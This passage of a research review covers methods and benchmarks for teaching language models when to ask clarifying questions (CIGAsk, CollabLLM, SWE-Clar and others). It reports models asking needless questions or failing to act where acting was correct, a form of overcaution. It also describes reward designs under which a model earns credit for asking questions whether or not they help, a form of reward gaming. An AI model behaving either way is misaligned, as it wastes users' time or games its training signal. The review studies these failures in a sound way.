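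Learning when to ask was harder. When Llama 2 could choose between asking and answering, it answered 44% of requests directly and scored 24.3. Its choices matched people's labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It did better than chance at answering directly when its answer would be right, so it may have learned something about its own knowledge that isn't reflected in the labels.

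*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), a slightly earlier method, applied the same idea to open-ended requests, such as asking for a pasta recipe. GPT-4 created 110 fictional people and wrote an ideal reply to each person's request. Mistral 7B then held ten conversations for each combination of person and request, without being given the person's description. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal reply most probable, trained the model on it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, a judge preferred the trained model's replies to the original's on 72% of tasks.

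Andukuri and colleagues found that a model trained only on good questions could lose its ability to answer and just keep asking questions. To prevent this, they also trained the model on its own final replies.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead. They simulated several ways the conversation might continue after a reply, with GPT-4o mini as the user, and averaged a reward over them:

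R = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement

Length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. A language model scores engagement from 0 to 1. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with the same model before training, with and without an instruction to ask questions. The table shows one of their four trained versions.

| Task | Before training | With an instruction | After training |
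|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: similarity to the intended article, out of 100 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The average improvement of 18.5% in the abstract is relative to the instructed model, and the absolute gains over that model were between 1.8 and 4 points. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. This study is better evidence that the training helped than the simulated tests are.

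*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) made the user's effort part of the reward. The agents looked for the functions that needed changing in a program, or searched the web for an answer. The researchers trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt's reward was the sum of three parts.

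- Task success, from 0 to 1.
- Questions. The agent gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy for the user. It lost 0.1 for each question the user could not answer, and 0.5 for each one that would make the user do work, such as reading code.
- The user's preferences about being asked. The agent gained 0.05 for respecting them, such as by asking one question at a time, and lost points for violating them.

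The researchers started from Seed-OSS 36B, an open-weight model, and used GPT-5 nano to simulate the users. They shortened the coding requests from an average of 194 words to 11. The table gives scores out of 100 on these short requests.

| Model | Found the right functions | Low effort for the user | Followed preferences about questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| Seed-OSS 36B before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
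| Trained on task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Trained on all three parts | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training on success alone improved the work just as much but did not improve the questions. The model trained on all three parts asked about every vague coding request, up from half, and rarely about complete ones. The middle column needs careful reading, because an agent also failed that test if it gave a wrong answer without asking. Some of the preferences were also odd, such as wanting every question to contain a joke.

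Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience try the models on real coding problems. The trained model got an average rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original and 3.79 for GPT-5, which solved more of the problems (85% against 71%). Participants thought the trained model asked about the right number of questions in 79% of sessions. But some complained of generic questions, and the model sometimes repeated itself when they could not supply a detail. Participants could also see the full problem description and a correct solution, so the model's questions were probably easier for them to answer than for someone who had really written an 11-word request.

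### CIGAsk: crediting each question for its answer

A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which question helped. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give each question its own credit. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a frozen copy of the model to measure how much more probable the correct answer becomes once the user has replied:

IG = log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without it)

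They call this counterfactual information gain. The information gain described earlier measures any reduction in uncertainty, but this version measures only movement towards the right answer, which the training program already has.

Suppose a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. The frozen model assigns the right figure a probability of 40%. After the question "Which period are you asking about?" and the reply "2019", the probability rises to 90%, a gain of ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81. If the question were "Could you provide more context?", the user might only repeat the request, and the gain would be about zero.

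The total reward for an attempt is F + 0.3 × ΣIG + A. F is the F1 score of the final answer, from 0 to 1. ΣIG is the sum of the gains from every question asked, with each gain limited to between −0.5 and 2. A depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

If the model thinks a request has probability p of being ambiguous, asking changes the expected value of A, this part of the reward, by 0.3(3p − 1). Asking therefore raises its expected value whenever p is above a third.

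The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4o simulating the user. The main dataset, PACIFIC, has 15,087 training questions about financial tables and text, of which 16% are ambiguous. The table shows results on 1,952 test questions.

| Method | F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, always answers | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Instructed to ask first every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
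| Instructed to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk 7B | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

The reported scores for two earlier training methods, ACT and SGP, were 0.681 and 0.726 with other models. When Li and colleagues retrained CIGAsk on those models, it scored 0.709 and 0.774, though the test procedures still differed.

CIGAsk 7B asks questions too often for a real assistant. If 160 of 1,000 requests were ambiguous, it would ask a question in response to about 140 of the ambiguous requests and 218 of the clear ones, so about 60% of its questions would be unnecessary. The version based on Gemma 2 9B asked in 81% of ambiguous cases and 3% of clear ones. For the same 1,000 requests, it would ask about 130 useful questions and 26 unnecessary ones, and many users would probably prefer it despite its slightly lower F1.

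The researchers also removed parts of the reward to see what each one did. Without A, the model asked in only 17% of ambiguous cases and F1 fell to 0.736. Without the credit for individual questions, it still asked in 76%, but F1 was 0.744. Reducing A's values from 0.3 to 0.1 gave an F1 of 0.702, which is worse than removing A. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may account for some of these differences. The case for the frozen copy is stronger, because F1 fell to 0.607 when the model being trained scored its own questions instead.

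The method also worked on two other datasets when the researchers trained a new model on each. On AbgCoQA, which has questions about passages of text, the method reached an F1 of 0.724, compared with 0.638 after training on examples alone. On AmbigNQ, a set of general-knowledge questions, the share of exact answers rose from 11% to 51%.

Li and colleagues also tested the trained model on datasets it had never seen. It answered about as well as the original Qwen model, and asked for clarification on 5.6% of questions in TriviaQA and 9.4% in NQ Open. Li and colleagues present this as suitably cautious, but Zhang and colleagues report that annotators judged about 56% of NQ Open questions to be ambiguous, so the model was probably asking too little. Its ability to judge when to ask may not have carried over well from financial tables.

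### Recovering what the request left out

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, did without labels of which requests are ambiguous. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model write the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant asked a simulated user questions, then wrote the description from which an image generator would work. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered:

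u = Σ wᵢχᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The sums cover the hidden details, wᵢ is the importance of detail i, and χᵢ is 1 if the final description includes that detail and 0 otherwise. In training, every detail had the same weight, so if the assistant recovered six of eight hidden details, the reward was 0.75.

The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 290 requests, with 32 attempts at each request per training step. The program subtracted the average reward of those attempts from each attempt's reward, so an attempt that scored 0.75 when the average was 0.5 counted as +0.25. Details that any attempt could guess therefore earned little credit, and most of the credit went to questions that drew out more information than usual.

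On 78 new requests, the assistant asked as many questions as there were hidden details. The untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When no questions were allowed, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%, so the training improved the questions and not the guesses.

In one study, 76 people each looked at a photograph and tried to get an assistant to reproduce it. They could stop answering questions whenever they liked.

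| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per image | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time per image | 534 s | 440 s |
| Words in all questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got better images in less time, though they read and wrote more. The trained assistant had learned to ask broad questions, such as "What specific details should be included in the background?", whereas the untrained one might ask about the colour of the lanterns. Broad questions work well when the user has the photograph in front of them, but someone with only a vague idea of the picture might find them much harder to answer.

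The training taught the assistant what to ask but not when to stop, because the program always stopped it after the right number of questions. When the assistant decided for itself, it usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. In the study with people, the participants decided when to stop. Pranav M R and colleagues compared the assistant only with its untrained version and only on image requests. Their study therefore shows that the skill transfers from simulated users to real ones, but not whether it transfers to other tasks, such as booking a flight or repairing code.

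### What a simulated user can teach wrongly

All these methods rely on simulated users because reinforcement learning needs far more conversations than people could supply. Pranav M R and colleagues used roughly 150,000 conversations in all. During training, the assistant can pick up bad habits from flaws in how the simulated users behave.

A simulated user normally has the complete request, answers at once and never gets annoyed. If it reveals too much, it also makes low-effort questions seem effective. Pranav M R and colleagues told their simulated user to give one detail at a time and deflect open-ended questions, but 31% of its answers to the trained assistant contained two or more hidden details. Although it rarely volunteered anything unrelated to the question, the assistant still had a reason to ask broad questions.

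Li and colleagues used a stricter simulated user, which kept its answers under 20 words, gave only the one fact requested, and pushed back when a question was vague. CIGAsk learned to ask narrow questions like "Which period are you asking about?" The tasks also differed, but the simulated user's rules probably influenced what each model learned.

A simulated user can also answer too inaccurately to train an assistant well. When Li and colleagues used a model with 3 billion parameters as the simulated user instead of GPT-4o, its answers matched the user's intention in only one of eight cases they checked. The assistant trained with it asked in 46% of ambiguous cases, compared with 87% for the one trained with GPT-4o.

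Pranav M R and colleagues trained a second assistant with simulated users who stopped answering at a random point, expecting it to learn to ask the most important questions first. With these impatient users, it recovered 65.9% of the details, while the assistant trained on patient users recovered 69.1%. The researchers suspect that real people stop when they feel they have said enough, rather than at a random point.

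The simulated users may also want what the assistant already expects, because both are language models trained on similar text. Suppose 95% of simulated travellers prefer to arrive the evening before a conference, but only 60% of real ones do. For the ticket with free changes, a wrong guess loses 3 and asking loses 1. Asking avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 in training and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 with real users. The assistant would learn not to ask, because 0.15 is less than 1, even though asking would be worthwhile for real users.

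STaR-GATE is especially prone to this problem because GPT-4 generated both the people and the ideal replies to them. An assistant could do well by finding out which type of person it is talking to and giving GPT-4's idea of what that type wants, which is close to inferring preferences from stereotypes. Starting from text written by real people, as Pranav M R and colleagues did with the photo descriptions, reduces the problem.

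### When asking earns the reward

If the reward favours questions, a model may ask them whether or not they help. In early experiments by Sun and colleagues, an agent with no bonus or penalty for questions asked an average of 4.65 questions, about half of them good. With penalties, it asked an average of 0.81, and 90% were good. Adding a small bonus raised the average to 1.10, with 93% good.

The size of a penalty for asking matters less than which attempts it applies to. Sun and colleagues limit each attempt's total reward to between 0 and 1, so an attempt that fails completely loses nothing for having bothered the user. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding the answer alone, and a 25% chance if it asks a question that takes the user half an hour of work. With the penalty of 0.5, a correct answer after asking earns 0.5, so asking earns 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 on average. Not asking earns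 0.1, so training favours asking. Without the limit, asking would earn 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 on average.

In CIGAsk, the penalty for asking applies only when the request is clear. If a request counts as ambiguous, the main version of the reward does not penalize a second or third question.

In both methods, the designer also sets these numbers once for all users and tasks. This training doesn't teach a model to ask more readily about a non-refundable ticket than about one with free changes, unless the training tasks differ in how serious a mistake would be. SGP, one of the methods compared with CIGAsk, has an adjustable penalty for asking. An assistant could raise the penalty for a busy user and lower it before an action it can't undo.

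### Whether an instruction would do

Before training a model, a developer can try telling it when to ask. Herlihy and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask about important factors only if the user had left them out. The instruction improved its film recommendations for vague requests and made little difference for complete ones, though the model often asked more than three questions at once. Telling it to consider whether it had enough information hardly changed its behaviour. They also tried a method between instruction and training, in which a program finds similar past conversations and picks the instruction that worked best in them. This did slightly better than the fixed instruction.

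In the CollabLLM experiments, the instruction alone achieved 61% of the trained model's gain in writing, 46% in coding and 27% in maths. Wu and colleagues call these improvements modest and note that the instructed model sometimes asked needless questions. An instruction can also make a model perform worse. In the PACIFIC test, the small Qwen model did worse when told always to ask than when it just answered. When told to choose between asking and answering, it asked more often about clear requests than ambiguous ones.

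Giving a model a tool for asking the user has equally mixed results. Seed-OSS 36B gained nothing from one before training, but in the tests by Pu and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5.2 gained a great deal with no special training. Stronger models probably need less help to use an answer well.

The trained models in these studies had between 3 and 36 billion parameters, so it is unknown how much this training would help the strongest current models. A developer with a strong model could reasonably start with a tool, an instruction that describes the consequences of a mistake, and a note on how busy the user is. Training makes more sense if the model still can't tell a vague request from a complete one. It need not take much compute, since the 7-billion-parameter version of CIGAsk took about 22 hours on eight H100 chips.

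## Measuring appropriate deference

How often a model asks questions is a poor measure of whether it asks at the right times, though it is the easiest figure to collect.

Suppose an assistant handles 100 requests. In 80 of them, a wrong guess loses 3, as with the flexible ticket, and in the other 20 it loses 40, as with the non-refundable one. The assistant guesses correctly 80% of the time, asking a question loses 1, and users always answer correctly.

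| Policy | Questions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 208 |
| Always ask | 100 | 100 |
| Ask in the 20 serious cases | 20 | 68 |
| Ask in 20 of the minor cases | 20 | 216 |

The last two policies ask equally often, but the one that asks in the wrong 20 cases loses more than three times as much as the other, and more than a policy that never asks.

### Better measures

Six measures together give a much better picture.

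- Needless questions: of the requests that were not worth a question, the share in which the assistant asked.
- Missed questions: of the requests that were worth a question, the share in which it did not ask.
- Excess loss: its total loss minus that of the best policy.
- Gain per question: the loss it avoids compared with never asking, divided by the number of questions.
- Calibration: how closely its confidence in its guesses matches how often they are right.
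- Response to stakes: how much more often it asks when a mistake would do more harm and the request is equally ambiguous.

| Policy | Needless | Missed | Excess loss | Gain per question | Response to stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0% | 100% | 140 | – | 0 points |
| Always ask | 100% | 0% | 32 | 1.08 | 0 points |
| Ask in the serious cases | 0% | 0% | 0 | 7 | +100 points |
| Ask in 20 minor cases | 25% | 100% | 148 | −0.4 | −25 points |

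Most of these measures can mislead when used alone. An assistant that asks about one serious request and guesses on the other 99 also gains 7 per question, but it loses 201 in total.

Testers should judge a question by what the assistant knew when it asked. The assistant would have guessed right in 16 of the 20 serious cases, but the best policy still asks in all 20. A tester who called a question needless whenever the guess would have been right would count 16 of those questions against the policy.

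The best policy also depends on the model. If a better model's guesses were right 98% of the time, guessing would have an expected loss of only 0.8 even on a serious request. That model should never ask, and its total expected loss would be 20.8. An answer key that lists "ask" as the correct response to the 20 serious requests would mark this model wrong 20 times.

This is only true if the model really is right that often, so calibration matters. A model that is 98% confident but right 80% of the time would also never ask, and would lose 208. To measure calibration fairly, testers need the model's guess and confidence for every request, including those where it asks, because otherwise they see only the guesses it acted on.

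### Tests that catch missed questions

Older benchmarks consist largely of queries labelled as clear or ambiguous. CLAMBER (2024) is one of these, and *CLAIM* still included it among its tests two years later. Many newer benchmarks start with a complete task, remove some information, and check whether the assistant finds it out.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) used GPT-4o to write three incomplete versions of each of 750 programming problems. One left out the goal, one left out technical requirements, and one replaced an exact term with a vague one. GPT-4o solved 89.0% of the clear problems but 8.9% of the incomplete ones.

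A scripted user then answered the agents' questions with prepared replies. The table shows four of the eleven agents, all of which used models that developers have since replaced.

| Agent | Missing requirements recovered | Average turn in which it recovered them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.40 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 39.6% | 1.58 |

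Aider looks fast only because the last column leaves out requirements that an agent never recovered. To correct for this, Li and colleagues also calculate a combined score that gives full credit for a requirement recovered in the first turn, 0.63 in the second, 0.5 in the third, and nothing if the agent never recovers it. A message with six questions still counts as one turn, even though the user has to answer all six.

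*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used gaps from real work. Its 100 tasks are based on software jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and each job had paid at least $4,000.

1. A coding agent interviews a simulated client that has the complete requirements.
2. In one run, the agent writes the software, which has to pass every acceptance test.
3. In a separate run, it answers about five questions on what the client wants. Keeping the runs apart prevents these questions from giving away requirements to the agent writing the software.

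GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, with 67 successful tasks and a score of 87.5% on the questions. GLM-5.3 Flash succeeded at the fewest software tasks, 39, and scored 73.2% on the questions. The researchers also ran two models without the interview and with the complete requirements.

| Model | No interview | Interview | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
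| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The difference between the last two columns roughly measures excess loss. Interviews helped a lot, but both models would have completed many more tasks if they had learned everything the client knew. Across the nine models, agents typically ended the interview with only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements fully disclosed.

When agents could also question the client while coding, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused outdated assumptions with current requirements.

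Neither benchmark can measure needless questions well. The researchers told the agents to clarify, and every task was missing something important. In SWE-Clar, an agent that asked the client 200 questions could get the same score as one that asked ten.

### Tests that also catch needless questions

To detect needless questions, a benchmark has to include requests where the missing information makes no difference. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,320 such problems about choosing an apartment, scheduling a meeting, sharing out objects and matching people into pairs. The model should act if at least one action is acceptable under every set of preferences that fits what the user has said.

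Suppose a traveller hasn't said whether price or speed matters more.

- If one flight is both the cheapest and the fastest, the assistant should book it.
- If the cheapest flight is slow, it should ask.
- If every flight is over the traveller's budget, knowing which matters more won't help. The assistant should propose relaxing a constraint, such as by raising the budget.

An exact solver computes the right response to each problem. The problems come in pairs with the same kind of gap, but the model should act in one and ask or propose a change in the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it makes both decisions correctly, so a model that always asks gets none.

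GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of problems and got both problems right in 85.6% of pairs. It failed to act in 14% of the problems where it should have acted, but made the wrong decision in only 0.8% of those where it should have asked or proposed a change. Claude 5 Sonnet's error rates were 22% and 4%. These models were too quick to ask or propose a change, whereas the agents in many tests of real tasks were too quick to guess. One likely reason for the difference is that the prompt listed asking as an option, so the models didn't have to think of it themselves.

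The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. On a separate set of 540 pairs, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 76.7% to 98.3% when the researchers specified exactly what an answer had to contain. Unclear instructions may therefore explain its needless questions better than a fixed tendency to ask.

Formatting can distort scores too. GPT-6 Astra correctly chose to relax a constraint in all 720 problems that required it, but every answer failed the full check because it lacked an entry that the checker required but the prompt had not clearly specified. In a follow-up test, the checker rejected 501 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 540 first replies because the model had put code-formatting marks around them.

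*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) found similar sensitivity in a test where all 500 prompts lacked crucial information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67%, far above most models of its time, but almost any addition to the prompt, such as a word limit, lowered its score.

The solver's definition of a needless question differs from the one in the 100-request example because it does not account for the stakes or the burden of asking. If no apartment is best in every case, the model has to ask, even if the user would barely notice the difference.

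### Tests against a published rule

A developer's rules can account for stakes and the user's time, as OpenAI's rule on clarifying questions does. SpecEval (Ahmed et al.) tested 46 OpenAI rules, including this one. The model judges gave only a yes-or-no verdict on each response, so the score for this rule doesn't distinguish asking needless questions from failing to ask necessary ones. With only 20 prompts per rule, a score of about 80% has a standard error of roughly nine percentage points.

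It is also unclear how far to trust the verdicts. Three people judged whether 60 responses complied with OpenAI's rules. Agreement between each pair of people was 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ahmed and colleagues note that this measure tends to be low when most responses comply, but the result still gives little reason to think that people or models can apply such rules consistently.

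OpenAI has also published tests of its Model Spec. They cover every part of the Spec about text conversations, though OpenAI says they include few prompts for such a broad document. They don't yet cover agents, which OpenAI evaluates internally, so outsiders can't use them to check the Spec's rule on agreeing on a scope of autonomy.

### Whether the hidden answer is the right one

When researchers delete a detail from a task, they know that it was in the original text but not whether a user would care about it. Suppose they delete ten details from a travel request and the traveller cares about four of them. An assistant that asks only about those four recovers 40% of the deleted details, while one that asks about all ten recovers 100% but wastes the traveller's time on six questions. LHAW reduced this problem by first checking which deletions affected the agents' success.

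Simulated users make the problem harder to see because they have a definite answer to every question about a deleted detail. In the image study by Pranav M R and colleagues, the simulated user was told to state no preference when the photo's description didn't cover the question, and it did so in 15% of its answers to the trained assistant. A real person might also have no preference about many details that the description did include.

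A benchmark may also accept only one question when several would work. The simulated user in *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) gives its one approved reply if the assistant's question means the same as the one approved question, and otherwise answers "irrelevant". If the approved question about the flight were "Which London?", an assistant that asked "Which conference is it?" would learn nothing, although a real user's answer would probably settle both the city and the dates. *CLAIM*'s score for how closely a question resembles a reference question has the same weakness.

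A task can also have more than one good solution. *SWE-Clar* checked that a second correct program for each task also passed its acceptance tests, which makes it less likely that an agent will fail for solving the task differently.

### Simulated users and real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much simulating the user matters. They used τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with 165 airline and shopping tasks, in which a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

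The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. People often sent short messages and left out details, whereas simulators tended to supply names and order numbers at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. An agent that forgets to ask for an order number will do well with a customer who has already given it, so missed questions go unnoticed in tests with such customers. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated user who states a phone number before the agent asks, and warns that the agent's score may not reveal the problem.

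People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic scoring, which checks whether the final database matches the expected one. They considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Using a stronger model as the simulator did not reliably help. In a small trial, prompting GPT-5 mini with instructions based on the study's findings made it resemble people more in some ways but less overall.

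In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) show that a simulated user can represent some groups better than others. They chose 18 shopping tasks on which a GPT-4o agent succeeded 50% of the time on average with a simulated user. The agent's success rate was almost the same with speakers of Standard American English, at 50.6%, but it fell to 39.4% with speakers of African American English and 33.4% with those aged 55 and over.

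The choice of simulator also affected the results. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Seshadri and colleagues add that simulation makes the hardest tasks look harder than they are, because the agent succeeded with American participants in 30.8% of the tasks it had failed all five times with the simulated user. Some of this difference is probably chance, because the researchers selected these tasks for their low scores.

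Simulated users can also give wrong answers. In *SWE-Clar*, a second copy of the model that played the client reviewed 4,418 of the client's replies and sent 561 back for revision. About 300 of those 561 were wrong, even though the client had the complete requirements. The revisions corrected most of the wrong replies but introduced errors into about 16 others.

Checking whether several simulators agree is not enough, because they can share a bias, as *Wrong Together* (2026) emphasises. Human checks also vary in strength. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user with people, nine members of a university read finished conversations and imagined being the user, so they had no preferences of their own at stake.

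Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same. This seems a sensible compromise, as long as the smaller set includes tasks where users are likely to leave something out.

### What a fuller test would add

A fuller test would report results separately for users with uncommon tastes. If five users each send the same 100 requests and all the wrong guesses fall on one of them, that user's error rate is five times the overall rate.

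| Policy | Loss for each of the four typical users | Loss for the fifth user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 1,040 | 208 |
| Ask in the serious cases | 20 | 260 | 68 |
| Always ask | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The averages are the same as before, but the policy with the lowest average leaves the fifth user with 13 times the loss of the others. The preferences in such a test should come from real people, because a model asked to invent unusual users may invent stereotypes.

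Testers could check for stereotyping with pairs of prompts that differ only in an identity cue, such as a name or dialect. They would need to compare both the assistant's guesses and its questions, since either can reflect a stereotype. They should run identical prompts several times to see how much the responses vary by chance. They would also need several cues for each identity, because different cues to the same identity have changed models' advice in opposite directions.

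A fuller test would also measure how carefully users check an answer after the assistant asks a question, since people in one experiment spent less time reviewing answers after being asked one. Researchers could randomly assign real users to an assistant that asks or one that doesn't, put mistakes in some of the answers, and count how many mistakes the users catch. Suppose one booking in ten contains a mistake that would lose 40, and a question lowers the share of mistakes that users catch from 50% to 40%. Each question then adds an average loss of 0.1 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.4. This hardly matters for a question that gains 7, but it would outweigh a gain of 0.3.

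The test should also include choices that the user should make even if the assistant can guess their preference well. Sturgeon and colleagues come closest to testing this. In another 500 of their prompts, a user asks the model to make an important life decision, says they will act on the reply, and gives a reason for not deciding themselves, such as stress. Models scored higher if they left the decision to the user. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%, though developers have since replaced the models tested. The typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

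A low score on this test isn't clearly a fault, because the user has asked for a decision and can still ignore the recommendation. An agent fails more seriously when it makes a choice the user never delegated, and these prompts can't test for that.

A better test would give an agent access to a user's email and an invitation that the user would almost certainly accept. In one version, the user has said nothing about invitations, so the agent should ask before replying. In the other, the user has told the agent to accept any invitation from this person, so it should accept without asking. The agent can be equally confident in both versions that the user would accept, so an agent that decides only by its confidence will get one of them wrong.
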